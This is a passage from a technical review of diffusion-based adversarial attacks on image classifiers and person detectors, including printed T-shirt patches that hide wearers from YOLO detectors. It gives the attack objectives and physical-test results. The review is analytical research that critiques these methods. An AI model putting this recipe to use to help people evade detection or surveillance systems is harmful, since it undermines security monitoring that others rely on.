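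A check of this size can rule out widespread failure of the kind Kuurila-Zhang and colleagues describe for SD-NAE, but it can't give a precise rate. The 22 people supplied 1,320 answers, but if they all saw the same 60 pictures, the number of pictures limits the precision. Treating those pictures as a simple random sample gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 4% to 19%. The result also doesn't extend to the other 852 classes, many of which differ in details that an attack could easily change. Separating the effect of the attack from the diffusion model's own mistakes would have required showing people unattacked pictures as well.

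Participants also couldn't answer "both", so a picture of a burger beside a banana may have counted as preserving its label, even though a classifier that outputs "banana" has identified an object in the picture. And choosing from options that include the true class is easier than naming the object unprompted. *Exploring Semantic-constrained Adversarial Example with Instruction Uncertainty Reduction* (2025) proposes an automatic measure that compares the meaning of each adversarial picture with that of an exemplar. This measure could be applied to far more pictures, but a picture that shows both objects might still score well.

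Collins and colleagues point out that an attacker could look through the pictures and discard any that had flipped. An attacker who needs only one usable picture can do this in minutes, so flipping hinders a real attack much less than it hinders a fair comparison of success rates.

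## Confining the change to part of the image

An attack can also preserve a picture's true label by changing only the background around the object. Other attacks change the object and keep the background. Both kinds use a mask, a grid of numbers that sets how much each part of the picture may change. Most of these attacks start from a photograph, so closeness to that photograph matters as well as realism and label preservation.

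### AdvDiffuser: protecting what the classifier relies on

*AdvDiffuser* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2023) computes its mask from the victim model using Grad-CAM, a standard method for finding which parts of an image led a classifier to a label. Grad-CAM weights the network's internal feature maps by how strongly each one raises the label's score, then adds them up to produce a coarse heat map, called a saliency map. The mask $m$ is the saliency map for the correct label, scaled to run from 0 to 1.

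AdvDiffuser starts from pure noise. At each step it denoises the current picture slightly, with the correct class $y$ as the condition, to get $z_0$. It then takes up to $I$ gradient steps that raise the victim's loss:

$$z_{i+1} = \Pi_{z_0,\,r_t}\big(z_i + \mathrm{sgn}\,\nabla L(f(z_i), y)\big), \qquad r_t = \gamma\, b_t$$

Here $\Pi$ pulls the result back into a ball of radius $r_t$ around $z_0$, measured in $L_2$ distance. The number $b_t$ is the diffusion model's noise scale at that step. Since $\gamma$ is at most 1, the change never exceeds the noise scale, and it shrinks as the noise does. Finally, AdvDiffuser blends the attacked picture $z$ with the original photograph $x$, to which it has added the right amount of noise for that step:

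$$x_{t-1} = m \odot \big(\sqrt{\bar\alpha_{t-1}}\,x + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_{t-1}}\,\epsilon\big) + (1-m) \odot z$$

The symbol $\odot$ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. Where $m$ is 1, the picture comes from the photograph, and it matches the photograph exactly at the last step, when no noise remains. The attack can freely change the pixels where $m$ is 0. The next denoising step works on the whole blend, so it can adapt the background to the object.

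For ImageNet, Chen, Gao and colleagues use 400 denoising steps, up to 25 gradient steps in each, and $\gamma = 0.4$. The 25 gradient steps may add less than one would expect, because the formula has no step size and the sign function changes every pixel value by a full unit. On an ImageNet-sized picture, the resulting move is hundreds of units long, while the ball's radius is below 1. The projection therefore sets the length of each move, and each step largely replaces the one before.

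The gradient steps also stop as soon as the victim classifier mislabels the image. Vaeth and colleagues found that an ordinary classifier mislabels heavily noised images even without an attack, so the attack probably does little until late in the sampling. AdvDiff gets a similar effect by starting its guidance late.

Even a weak mask keeps the generated image close to the photograph, because AdvDiffuser applies the mask at every step. With $m = 0.05$, the share of an area that doesn't come from the photograph shrinks by 5% at each blend. After 100 blends it would be 0.6%, ignoring what the denoiser does in between. Only areas where the mask is almost exactly zero can change freely, which probably explains how an attack that starts from pure noise can end up so close to the photograph.

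However, at intermediate mask values, blending two pictures with independent noise partly cancels the noise, leaving a fraction $m^2 + (1-m)^2$ of its variance. At $m = 0.5$ that is half the variance the denoiser is trained to handle, so it may remove real texture as if it were noise. If so, the border between object and background would look too smooth instead of showing a sharp seam.

The mask also protects the regions the classifier relies on, which aren't always part of the object. If a classifier recognises sharks partly by open water, Grad-CAM will highlight some of the water, and AdvDiffuser will preserve it while leaving parts of the shark free to change. The attack is then harder, because it has to overcome the cues that support the correct label. It is also less certain that people will still see a shark.

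### AdvDiffuser's results

In 2023, AdvDiffuser cut the accuracy of a WideResNet-50-2 trained to resist attacks to 0.5% on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. The altered pictures stayed close to the originals, with an LPIPS of 0.05 and an SSIM of 0.97. The best known norm-bounded attack, with a limit of 4/255, left the same network 38.1% accurate. AdvDiffuser also cut the accuracy of two ResNet-50 networks trained to resist attacks to 0.2% and 0.6%. GA-PGD, a variant of the attack that won a 2021 competition for unrestricted attacks, left the three networks between 1.0% and 5.6% accurate but changed the pictures more, with an LPIPS of 0.24 to 0.34.

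AdvDiffuser had access to the gradients of the networks it attacked, so these results don't show whether its images would also fool other networks. They also don't show that the networks' training failed at its purpose, which was to resist small pixel changes.

The table of AdvDiffuser's results on CIFAR-10, a dataset of very small photographs, labels its figures attack success rates, but they make sense only as the accuracy that remains after the attack. They are 0.27% for an undefended network and 9.81%, 11.10% and 11.77% for three hardened ones. If these were success rates, AdvDiffuser would almost never fool the undefended network and would do better against the hardened ones. The success rate on the hardened networks is therefore about 90%, not the "near 100%" that the abstract gives for the most robust models. This is still a large effect, since GA-PGD left the same three networks at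 least 80% accurate.

When there is no photograph to preserve, AdvDiffuser sets the mask to zero everywhere and generates a new picture. Chen, Gao and colleagues tested this with female faces on the hardened gender classifier that Song and colleagues had attacked. The classifier labelled 99.1% of AdvDiffuser's faces male, compared with 91.1% for the older GAN attack. AdvDiffuser's FID was 8.4, compared with 15.6 for the GAN attack.

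*ScoreAdv* (Huang and Tang, 2025), a later attack that uses the same blend, shows more clearly how much the saliency map matters. It replaces the PGD steps with a push like AdvDiff's, and Grad-CAM with ScoreCAM, which needs no gradients. ScoreCAM multiplies the photograph by each feature map in turn, leaving only the parts that map highlights visible, and runs the classifier on the result. Feature maps that keep the score for the correct class high get more weight in the final saliency map.

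With ResNet-50 as the victim, ScoreCAM gave a success rate of 97.6% and an FID of 44.9, compared with 92.6% and 56.8 for Grad-CAM. ScoreCAM did better on both measures, so the choice of map evidently matters. Simply protecting less of the photograph would be expected to raise success but make the image less similar to the original. The comparison has no run without a mask, so it doesn't measure the effect of masking itself.

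### Replacing the whole background

It is not entirely clear which parts of an image AdvDiffuser's soft mask protects. *ObjectCompose* (Malik, Huzaifa and colleagues, 2024) sets a firm boundary, using a segmentation model to outline the object that a given class name refers to. A second model captions the photograph. A version of Stable Diffusion trained for inpainting (filling in missing parts of a picture) then paints a new background around the object.

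Malik and colleagues make the background adversarial by adjusting the latent and the caption's numerical representation for 30 rounds, using ResNet-50's gradient. They set no limit on how far the background may depart from the original.

They also generated backgrounds from the caption alone, without an attack, so that the effect of the attack can be separated from that of a new background. The table gives accuracy on 1,000 photographs. The last column is recalculated without ResNet-50.

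| Background | ResNet-50 (surrogate) | Average of six other classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.5% | 97.6% |
| New, from the caption | 93.9% | 90.6% |
| New, adversarial | 2.0% | 24.9% |

A new background alone lowers the other classifiers' accuracy by seven points, and the adversarial changes lower it by another 66. This is strong transfer for pictures whose objects haven't changed. Two classifiers trained on restyled pictures, which was meant to make them rely less on backgrounds, did no better. Their average accuracy fell from 87.8% to 13.4%. An object detector was less affected. Its average precision, a score that combines finding objects with placing their boxes correctly, fell from 58.0 to 37.1, but that attack used a classifier's gradient, not the detector's.

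The selection of photographs helped the method. Malik and colleagues began with 30,000 photographs that classifiers labelled correctly. They then removed classes such as "mountain tent", where the background may be part of what the label describes, and photographs that the segmentation model had outlined poorly. The 1,000 test photographs came from the 5,505 that remained. On an arbitrary photograph, a poor outline could cut off part of the object or preserve some of the background.

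Keeping the object fixed also doesn't guarantee that it will be the only object in the picture. Nothing restricts the new background, so the optimiser could add a second object there, much as NatADiff could put a banana beside a burger.

### ObjectAdv: attacking the object

Zhao, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *ObjectAdv*, argue for changing the object instead. Objects usually contain edges and complex texture, which hide small changes better than a clear sky does. The object also largely determines the classifier's output, so changes there should have more effect.

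ObjectAdv finds the object with the cross-attention maps of Stable Diffusion, which DiffAttack had used as a second surrogate. It inverts the photograph, takes the attention map for each word of the true class name, averages it over the denoising steps and scales it. Cells above 0.5 belong to the object. For a name such as "monarch butterfly", the mask $M$ includes every cell that either word marks. During the attack, ObjectAdv keeps restoring the original latent $z$ outside the mask:

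$$z^{*} \leftarrow M \odot z^{*} + (1-M) \odot z$$

It does the same to the attention maps. Unlike AdvDiffuser's mask, this one depends on where the diffusion model finds the named object, not on which parts of the image the victim model relies on. The mask is also binary, which could leave visible seams.

The prompt changes partway through denoising. It names the true class in the early steps, while the layout and shape are forming. For the later steps, Zhao and colleagues ask ChatGPT for what they call a synonym, but their example replaces "lorikeet" with "cockatoo", a different bird. Switching names late gave an undistorted picture that still fooled the classifier. The lorikeet was deformed when the prompt said "cockatoo" throughout, and the attack failed when it kept "lorikeet", though the bird was preserved.

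The published settings list five inversion steps out of 50 and an attack over the last five denoising steps, which leaves few, if any, steps for the early stage. If these are the same five steps, the attack covers all the denoising from the inverted latent, and the layout comes from the photograph rather than the first prompt.

In each of 20 rounds, ObjectAdv adjusts the latent to reduce

$$-10\,L\big(f(x_{\text{adv}}), y\big) + \rho(\bar A, \bar A^{*}) + 100\,\|S - S^{*}\|^2 + 100\,E$$

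The first term rewards any wrong label. The second is the correlation between the cross-attention maps of the original and altered pictures, so lowering it moves the content away from the true class. The third term preserves the layout through the self-attention maps $S$ and $S^{*}$, as in DiffAttack.

The last term, $E$, applies to the boundary between the object and its surroundings. ObjectAdv widens the mask to include a strip around the object and compares the two self-attention maps inside the widened mask. A Fourier transform splits the difference into coarse and fine patterns, and a filter keeps the coarse ones. The places where a coarse mismatch remains form a new mask $M'$, and the penalty is $E = |M' \odot (S - S^{*})|$. This penalty discourages changes that would make the object and its surroundings fit together differently than in the photograph. Zhao and colleagues call it an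 edge smoother, although it doesn't blur any pixels.

ObjectAdv fooled ResNet-50 on 99.2% of 1,000 photographs, with an LPIPS of 0.053 and an SSIM of 0.914. DiffAttack fooled it on 96.3%, with an LPIPS of 0.137 and an SSIM of 0.767. A faster version of ObjectAdv, ObjectAdv-I, attacks only the last denoising step. It fooled ResNet-50 every time and took 4.5 seconds per photograph instead of 15.2, with a slightly higher LPIPS of 0.067.

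These closeness scores are averages over the whole picture, so attacks that leave most of it unchanged tend to score better. If the object fills a quarter of the picture and the rest is unchanged, an overall SSIM of 0.914 means an average of 0.66 inside the object. The scores are better than those Shaar and colleagues got by merely encoding and decoding photographs, which is surprising for an attack that works on latents. Either the two groups measured closeness under different conditions, or ObjectAdv restores the original pixels outside the mask at the end, a step that its formulas don't include.

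Neither score measures whether the bird is still a lorikeet. ObjectAdv changes the object, using a prompt that names a similar class, so it is more likely than a background attack to make the original label wrong.

### Diff-PGD: a diffusion pass inside every gradient step

Xue, Araujo and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion-Based Adversarial Sample Generation for Improved Stealthiness and Controllability*, make a small change to ordinary PGD. Before the classifier sees the picture, a diffusion model adds a little noise and removes it again. Writing this pass as $D$, the update in their attack, Diff-PGD, is

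$$x^{k+1} = \Pi_{x,\varepsilon}\big(x^{k} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\,\nabla_{x^k} L(f(D(x^{k})), y)\big)$$

As in DiffAttack, the gradient in Diff-PGD accounts for the denoising, so the attack favours changes that survive it. Ten updates produce an image, $x^{k}$, that stays within the pixel limit of 16/255 but looks noisier than its denoised version, $D(x^{k})$. The denoised version looks more natural, but the formula does not keep it within that limit, so this output may be unrestricted.

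The regional variant adds a mask $M$ that is 1 where the picture may change, the opposite of AdvDiffuser's convention. After each denoising step inside $D$, it replaces everything outside this region with a noised copy of the current picture, which is still identical to the original there. The denoiser therefore fills in the region using the original surroundings as context. The gradient step also changes only the pixels inside the region.

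In the tests, the region was a randomly placed square with sides 40% as long as the picture's, covering 16% of its area. It could fall on the object, the background or the border between them. Regional PGD left a visibly noisy square, while the diffusion version blended in better. Xue, Araujo and colleagues support this comparison with example pictures but give success rates only for attacks on the whole picture, so how much confining Diff-PGD to a square lowers its success rate is unknown. Without a mask, Diff-PGD fooled two vision transformers on 100% and 99.6% of the pictures.

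Passing the gradient back through three denoising steps takes about 20 GB of memory. Treating the denoiser's derivative as a constant, much as ACA does, cut this to 4 GB and halved the time. The attack still succeeded 99.6% of the time against ResNet-50. The approximation is probably safer here than in ACA because the image is taken only 6% of the way to noise, and the output stays close to the input.

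A user can also choose the region and its style. For example, Xue, Araujo and colleagues first repaint part of a car to match a reference picture, then run the regional attack. An earlier method, AdvCam, optimized style, smoothness and the classifier's loss together, and balancing them was difficult. In the two-stage method, the repainting deliberately departs from the original image within the region, and the diffusion pass then repairs some of the flaws left by the repainting. The same approach also works for printed patches.

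### What confinement costs

ObjectAdv's component tests isolate the effect of the mask on success against the surrogate. Zhao and colleagues kept the rest of the attack and changed only the region, with ResNet-50 as the victim:

| Region attacked | Success | FID |
|---|---|---|
| Whole picture | 99.5% | 39.6 |
| Object, from attention maps | 99.2% | 26.8 |
| Object, from a segmentation model | 96.2% | 30.4 |
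| Region from DiffAttack's masked version | 90.3% | 30.0 |
| Random region | 84.6% | 34.5 |

Confining the attack to the object barely reduced its success and brought the pictures much closer to ordinary photographs by this measure. The result for the random region shows that location matters too, unless that region was also much smaller. Without the regions' areas, we can't separate the effect of location from the effect of size. A difference in area may also explain why the attention maps beat a dedicated segmentation model, since coarse maps could include a margin around the object and so give the attack more room.

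The seam penalty lowered FID from 30.5 to 26.8, as intended, and reduced attack success by 0.2 points. Switching the prompt raised attack success from 93.8% to 99.2%, but also raised FID from 24.8 to 26.8.

Confining the change reduces transfer far more. Zhao and colleagues ran DiffAttack with and without a mask to confine the change. The averages below exclude ResNet-50, the surrogate.

| Attack | Success against ResNet-50 | Average success against five others | LPIPS |
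|---|---|---|---|
| DiffAttack, whole picture | 96.3% | 62.0% | 0.137 |
| DiffAttack, masked | 92.1% | 36.7% | 0.127 |
| ObjectAdv | 99.2% | 45.3% | 0.053 |
| ObjectAdv-I | 100.0% | 50.5% | 0.067 |

The mask lowered DiffAttack's success rate by four points against the surrogate but by 25 against the other classifiers, and it reduced LPIPS only slightly. ObjectAdv did better than the masked DiffAttack, though it transferred less well than the unmasked version.

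Zhao and colleagues reply that other attacks transfer well mainly because they distort the pictures. When they counted only pictures with a PSNR above 22, DiffAttack's average transfer fell to 33.2%, while ObjectAdv's fell only to 40.8%. But they apparently counted rejected pictures as failures. Under this rule, AdvDiff's success against ResNet-50 itself fell from 98.8% to 1.2%, because AdvDiff generates new pictures and doesn't try to match an original.

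DiffAttack's success against the surrogate fell by 44% and its transfer by 47%. Those are roughly the drops one would expect if the accepted pictures transferred about as well as the rejected ones. The filter therefore shows that ObjectAdv produces more pictures that are both close and transferable, but not that distortion causes DiffAttack's transfer. (ObjectAdv's own figures fit this reading less well, since its transfer fell by 4.5 points although nearly all its pictures should have passed.)

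Malik and colleagues' backgrounds transferred better than any of these attacks, and the six other classifiers were wrong about three quarters of the time. But their attack could repaint the background completely, while ObjectAdv had to stay close to a photograph, so this doesn't show that the background is a better target in general. A fair comparison would run the same attack twice, once with a mask and once with its inverse, at equal LPIPS and with regions of equal area. People would also need to say what the images show, since the two masks could make the original label wrong in different ways.

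## Adversarial patches for object detectors

An adversarial patch is a visible picture, such as a print on a T-shirt, that makes a detector miss the object carrying it. The attacker can't edit the image that the detector receives, so the patch has to work through a camera. The review *Adversarial Patch and Camouflage Attacks on Aerial Object Detection* explains that printing, lighting and the camera largely destroy small pixel changes. A patch covers only a small area, but there is no limit on how much it can change each pixel there, so its changes can be strong enough to survive. The attacker usually also wants one patch that works on many people in many scenes.

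Realism here concerns the patch itself, which should pass for an ordinary print because bystanders will see it. Closeness to an original image matters only if the attacker starts from a particular picture, and label preservation is rarely in doubt because the wearer is still obviously a person.

Early patches did badly on realism. In *Adversarial Camouflage*, Duan, Ma and colleagues (2020) showed 130 people adversarial images one at a time and asked whether each was natural and realistic. Participants said yes for 19.0% of images with a plain patch, 77.3% of images altered by PGD with a limit of 16/255, and 80.7% of images from AdvCam, which disguises its changes as a natural style such as stains or snow. The gap between PGD and AdvCam could be due to chance, since each figure has a standard error of about 1.5 points. All these images targeted a classifier, not a detector. When printed, PGD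 images needed a limit of 128/255 to work at all, which made the changes conspicuous.

### Average precision

A detector returns a list of boxes, each with a confidence score. A box usually counts as correct if the area it shares with a person's true box is at least half the area that the two cover together. To compute average precision (AP), one goes down the list from the most confident box. Each time a new person turns up, one notes the precision, which is the share of boxes so far that are correct. AP is the average of these values over all the people in the test, with zero for anyone the detector never finds. Suppose there are four people and the boxes are, in order, right, right, wrong and right:

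$$\mathrm{AP} = \frac{1 + 1 + \tfrac{3}{4} + 0}{4} \approx 69\%$$

Mean average precision (mAP) averages AP over classes, so with "person" as the only class the two are the same.

A stronger attack lowers the detector's average precision (AP) more. However, AP depends on the order of the confidence scores, not their size. A patch that halved every score could leave AP unchanged, even though a security camera with a fixed confidence threshold would start missing people.

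The starting AP also varies between papers. In *Diffusion to Confusion*, Lin, Chu and colleagues (2023) use the detector's own detections in the unpatched photographs as ground truth, so AP starts at 100% and people the detector had already missed don't count. They also measured how much a patch lowers AP just by covering part of a person. A square of random noise lowered AP to 72.8% on average across nine detectors, and an unoptimised natural-looking picture lowered it to 66.2%.

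### Two ways to make a natural patch

Lin and colleagues start with a picture that Stable Diffusion generates from a prompt, such as a dog or a car. At each update, they add noise to the patch $P$, denoise it with the same prompt to get $P'$, and paste $P'$ onto the people in a batch of $N$ photographs, with random changes in brightness, contrast and noise. They then adjust $P$ to reduce

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_j\big(o_{ij}\,c_{ij}\big) + \lambda\,\mathrm{TV}(P')$$

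Here $o_{ij}$ is the detector's confidence that box $j$ in photograph $i$ contains any object, and $c_{ij}$ is its probability that the object is a person. The first term lowers the score of the most confidently detected person in each photograph. The second term, total variation, keeps the patch smooth by penalising differences between neighbouring pixels.

As in Diff-PGD, the gradient flows back through a diffusion pass, but this pass adds much more noise, going about halfway to pure noise. The amount of noise controls a trade-off. Patches made with little noise resembled those from older GAN methods, while patches made with a lot looked good, but the detector's gradient hardly changed them.

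The prompt helps the patch look natural and barely weakens the attack. When Lin and colleagues dropped the prompt after generating the first picture, the patch lost its natural look and lowered the average precision (AP) of the detector YOLOv4-tiny to 8.2%. A dog patch made with the prompt throughout lowered it to 8.5%.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Natural Adversarial Patch Generation Method Based on Latent Diffusion Model*, rely on a narrow model instead of a prompt. They trained a diffusion model only on cats, using about 5,000 photographs, so that whatever it produces should look like a cat. Their attack, the Latent Diffusion Patch, optimises the noise from which sampling starts. It writes that noise as $z_T = \mu + \sigma\varepsilon$, with $\varepsilon$ drawn from a standard Gaussian, and adjusts $\mu$ and $\sigma$. A penalty keeps the result close to the kind of noise the model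 can turn into a realistic picture. In its standard form, it is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(\mu^2 + \sigma^2 - \log\sigma^2 - 1\big)$$

which is zero at $\mu = 0$ and $\sigma = 1$ and grows as either moves away. Further terms keep the patch smooth and its colours printable.

### Attack strength compared with plain and GAN patches

Both groups used the INRIA Person dataset, which has 614 training and 288 test photographs, and both attacked YOLO, a widely used family of fast detectors. Lin and colleagues attacked seven versions of it and two detectors of other designs, Faster R-CNN and Deformable DETR. Chen, Liu and colleagues attacked five versions.

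The table gives AP when the natural patches are tested on the detector they were made for. The plain patch, by Simen Thys and colleagues, has no natural-image constraint. The GAN patch, by Yu-Chih-Tuan Hu and colleagues, comes from searching a GAN's latent space. Ranges mark results that the published tables report inconsistently.

| Detector | Plain | GAN | Diffusion to Confusion | Latent Diffusion Patch |
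|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 2.1–2.7% | 12.1% | 11.6% | 11.7% |
| YOLOv3 | 22.5% | 34.9% | 28.5% | 32.0% |
| YOLOv3-tiny | 8.7% | 10.0% | 8.3% | 13.4–13.8% |
| YOLOv4 | 12.9% | 22.6% | 14.5% | 19.3–26.3% |
| YOLOv4-tiny | 3.3% | 8.7% | 8.5% | 15.5% |

The plain patch is the strongest on four of the five detectors. Its lead may be larger than it appears, because Lin and colleagues state that it was trained only on YOLOv2. However, Chen, Liu and colleagues list the same figures as if each detector had its own plain patch.

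The advantage of diffusion over a GAN is less clear. Diffusion to Confusion does much better than the GAN on YOLOv3 and YOLOv4 but roughly the same on YOLOv2 and YOLOv4-tiny, and the Latent Diffusion Patch does worse than the GAN on both tiny detectors. Lin and colleagues describe their patches as stronger than the GAN patch across different detectors, but their average results support this only for a patch trained on all nine detectors at once, which lowered average AP to 32.4%. When both patches were trained on YOLOv4-tiny, the GAN patch was slightly stronger, with an average AP of 37.0% compared with 38.4% for diffusion.

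Much of the effect is specific to the detector used in training. Averaged over Lin and colleagues' nine single-detector patches, AP was 21.1% on the training detector and 46.0% on the others. Compared with the unoptimised picture, optimisation lowered AP by 45 points on the training detector but only 20 on the others. The Latent Diffusion Patch shows the same pattern, with averages of 18.5% and 44.1%.

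An attacker can also make a patch without access to the detector's gradients. Lapid, Mizrahi and Sipper (2023), in *Patch of Invisibility*, searched a GAN's latent space using only the detector's outputs and a budget of 110,000 queries. Their best patch cut AP on YOLOv4-tiny to 16.3%, close to the 14.5% they measured for the GAN patch made with gradients.

### What people thought of the patches

If diffusion adds little attack strength, the case for using it depends on realism. Lin and colleagues asked 114 people to label patches as natural or unnatural, after showing them examples of what counted as natural. The diffusion patch got 69.3% natural votes, compared with 14.0% for the GAN patch, 2.6% for the plain patch and nearly 100% for a real photograph.

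These percentages correspond to 79, 16 and 3 votes out of 114, which suggests that a single picture represented each method. A second part of the survey is stronger evidence. Participants compared pairs of diffusion and GAN patches made for the same detector, and found the diffusion patch more natural in 64% to 93% of cases, depending on the detector.

A method's rating can depend heavily on which patches are shown. Lapid and colleagues had 40 people rate three of Hu's GAN patches on a seven-point scale, then converted the ratings to scores out of 100. The three patches scored 54, 100 and 25, an average of 59.6, compared with 72.3 for Lapid and colleagues' own patches and 14.6 for plain ones. Plain patches scored badly in both surveys, but the GAN method scored poorly in one and respectably in the other.

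Chen, Liu and colleagues report a naturalness of 87.3% for their cat patches. This is an average score out of 100 from 30 people, so it doesn't mean that 87% of people took the patch for a real photograph, and it can't be compared with the 69.3% for Diffusion to Confusion. *Towards Benchmarking and Assessing Visual Naturalness of Physical World Adversarial Attacks* (2023) criticises judging each attack in its own way and offers a shared set of human ratings, though for driving scenes, not clothing.

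### Physical tests

Lin and colleagues printed their patch on T-shirts and filmed two people moving about two metres from a webcam, indoors and outdoors. AP on YOLOv4-tiny was 23.3% indoors and 22.7% outdoors, compared with 8.5% when they pasted the patch into photographs digitally. If AP would otherwise have been 100% in both the filmed and digital tests, the printed patch lowered it by about five sixths as much as the digital one. A T-shirt with an ordinary picture would have been a useful control, since the unoptimised picture alone lowered this detector's AP to 63.8% in the digital test.

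Chen, Liu and colleagues attached their cat patch to cardboard and filmed people holding it in a room, in a corridor and outdoors. They tested patches 23 and 33 cm square at a distance of two to three metres. Indoors, the patch succeeded against YOLOv3 75% of the time. Their digital results are given as average precision (AP), so they can't be compared directly with this figure to measure how much success was lost in the physical test. The detector also labelled the patch as a cat, so the image was still recognisable to it after optimisation.

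A distance of two or three metres favours the attacker. Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, photographed 30 printed patches of various kinds in 540 frames, varying distance, angle and light. Average precision (AP) rose from 60% to 85% as the camera moved back to nine metres, meaning the attacks weakened with distance, and brighter light weakened them too. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) reported high success for a newer patch across the distances and angles it tested.

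Wang, Ma and Jiang (2024) assembled the largest collection of photographs of diffusion-made patches for *BadPatch*. They put nine designs on T-shirts and took 1,131 photographs with 20 participants in places such as a cafeteria, a subway station and a shopping mall. YOLOv5s often failed to detect the people wearing the shirts, including in group photographs.

### Newer patches and whole-surface camouflage

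BadPatch starts from a picture of the attacker's choice, so it matters how close the patch stays to that picture. Like DiffAttack, it inverts the picture partway to noise and changes the latent, but it keeps the change within a fixed limit. Wang, Ma and Jiang measured success as the share of people the detector missed. With patches trained on YOLOv4-tiny, BadPatch reached 79.1%, the GAN patch 78.9% and Diffusion to Confusion 75.0%. Newer detectors are also vulnerable when the attacker has their gradients. Success against YOLOv12s was 63.7%, compared with 17.4% for the unaltered picture. Success against Faster R-CNN was lower, at 38.5%, compared with 23.3% for the unaltered picture.

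Running the optimisation a second time raised attack success by an average of three points across four detectors, but lowered the patch's CLIP similarity to a description of the original picture by nearly ten points. That score measures whether the patch still shows the same subject. Wang, Ma and Jiang did not ask people whether the patch looked like an ordinary print.

In the benchmark by Zheng and colleagues, which tested all attacks under one protocol, natural patches did far worse than in the papers that introduced them. Person AP was 33.9% with the plain patch, 73.5% with the GAN patch and 71.2% with Diffusion to Confusion, where a lower AP means a stronger attack. Differences from the original tests in patch size, placement and choice of detectors may all have contributed.

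Natural patches have an advantage against defences that find and remove patches. One such defence, SAC, raised AP by 18.5 points for the plain patch but by only 0.2 for Diffusion to Confusion. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to training data, since natural patches look unlike the patches the defences had learned from. After they retrained SAC on a wider range of patches, AP against Diffusion to Confusion rose from 68.5% to 76.5%. But the diffusion patch was a weaker attack to begin with, so the plain patch still left a lower AP under five of the six defences they compared. Under the sixth, NAPGuard, which was designed with natural patches in mind, the two were almost equal.

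Some recent attacks drop the limit on area as well as the limit on pixel changes. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (Fang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) uses a diffusion model to restyle a vehicle's whole surface so that it resembles its surroundings or something common in the scene. On ordinary photographs, this cut Faster R-CNN's AP from 85.6% to 15.8%, while BadPatch left it at 73.8% and the GAN patch at 75.4%. Much of that difference may come from the larger area. In a physical test, projecting the camouflage onto small 3D-printed models clearly lowered the detector's confidence, but this is quite different from painting a real car.

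Their survey also tested a different kind of realism by asking participants which version best matched a reference texture. Participants chose the new method in 53.1% of cases when the reference was the immediate surroundings and in 85.3% when it was a typical feature of the scene. A car in a parking lot can closely match the trees and still look odd to people as a car. Clothing has less of this problem because camouflage prints are already common. In *AdvTiles*, Wang, Long and colleagues (2026) built full-body camouflage from small optimised tiles, then made real garments and tested them at several distances and angles.

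## How realism is measured and what people notice

Having people judge every image is slow and expensive, so most papers on adversarial images rely on automatic scores. The scores below make different comparisons, and a good result on one doesn't imply a good result on another.

| Score | What it takes as input | Property it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| SSIM | An image and its original | Closeness |
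| LPIPS | An image and its original | Closeness |
| TOPIQ, full-reference version | An image and its original | Closeness, with more weight on the main subject |
| TOPIQ, no-reference version | An image alone | Technical quality, which overlaps with realism |
| Inception Score | A set of images | Realism, weakly |
| FID | A set of images and a set of photographs | Realism of the set as a whole |

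None of these scores tests label preservation.

### Comparing an image with its original

Wang, Bovik and colleagues (2004), in *Image Quality Assessment*, designed SSIM because pixel error is a poor guide to how good an image looks. SSIM compares small matching windows of the two images for average brightness, contrast and the pattern that remains once brightness and contrast are equalised. In its usual form, the score for windows $x$ and $y$ is

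$$\mathrm{SSIM}(x,y) = \frac{(2\mu_x\mu_y + C_1)(2\sigma_{xy} + C_2)}{(\mu_x^2+\mu_y^2+C_1)(\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2+C_2)}$$

where $\mu$ is a window's mean, $\sigma^2$ its variance and $\sigma_{xy}$ the covariance of the two windows. The small constants $C_1$ and $C_2$ prevent division by numbers near zero. Averaging over all windows gives the score for the image, and identical images score 1.

To show how SSIM differs from pixel error, Wang, Bovik and colleagues distorted a photograph of a boat in five ways, each with a mean squared error of 210 (a root-mean-square error of about 14.5 brightness levels). Shifting the brightness by a constant gave an SSIM of 0.99 and stretching the contrast gave 0.92, but blurring gave 0.71 and heavy JPEG compression 0.69. The stretched version is visibly different from the original, but they considered its high score correct because nearly all of the structure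 survives. An attacker can therefore get a good SSIM with an obvious change of tone.

Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*, define LPIPS as a distance between the features that a trained network computes for an image $x$ and a distorted version $x_0$:

$$d(x,x_0) = \sum_l \frac{1}{H_l W_l}\sum_{h,w}\big\| w_l \odot (\hat y^{\,l}_{hw} - \hat y^{\,l}_{0hw})\big\|_2^2$$

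Here $\hat y^{\,l}_{hw}$ is the list of features that layer $l$ produces at location $(h,w)$, scaled to length 1. The weights $w_l$ set how much each feature counts. The formula squares the weighted differences, averages them over each layer's $H_l \times W_l$ locations, and adds the averages across layers.

Zhang, Isola and colleagues collected 484,000 human judgements to test and tune this distance. For most of them, a person saw a 64-by-64-pixel patch and two distorted versions of it, and chose the version closer to the original. People agreed with each other 73.9% of the time. Distances from three ordinary classification networks, before any tuning, matched people's choices 67.0% to 68.9% of the time, compared with 63.1% for SSIM and 63.2% for plain pixel distance. Since guessing would give 50%, LPIPS is a clear improvement, but it closes only about half of the gap between SSIM and people.

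They used small patches partly to reduce the influence of the picture's subject on the answers. Their data therefore support LPIPS as a measure of low-level similarity, not as a test of whether a whole photograph looks doctored. LPIPS also uses features from classifiers, the kind of network that adversarial images are made to mislead. An image that transfers well might shift those features, and so raise its LPIPS, without looking any different to a person.

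LPIPS compares two images, but an image made from noise has no original to compare it with. Using another photograph of the same class would be meaningless, since two ordinary photographs of different mushrooms can be far apart by LPIPS. For VENOM, Kuurila-Zhang and colleagues used the image that the same noise produces without an attack. This is a sensible way to measure what the attack changed, but the unattacked image may itself look artificial, in which case a low LPIPS only means that the attacked image has similar flaws.

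SSIM and LPIPS both average over the whole image, whereas people look mainly at the subject. Chen, Mo and colleagues (2023), in *TOPIQ*, compare two distorted versions of a photograph of birds. People prefer the version with clear birds and a noisy background, but SSIM and LPIPS both give the other version a better score because the background covers most of the picture.

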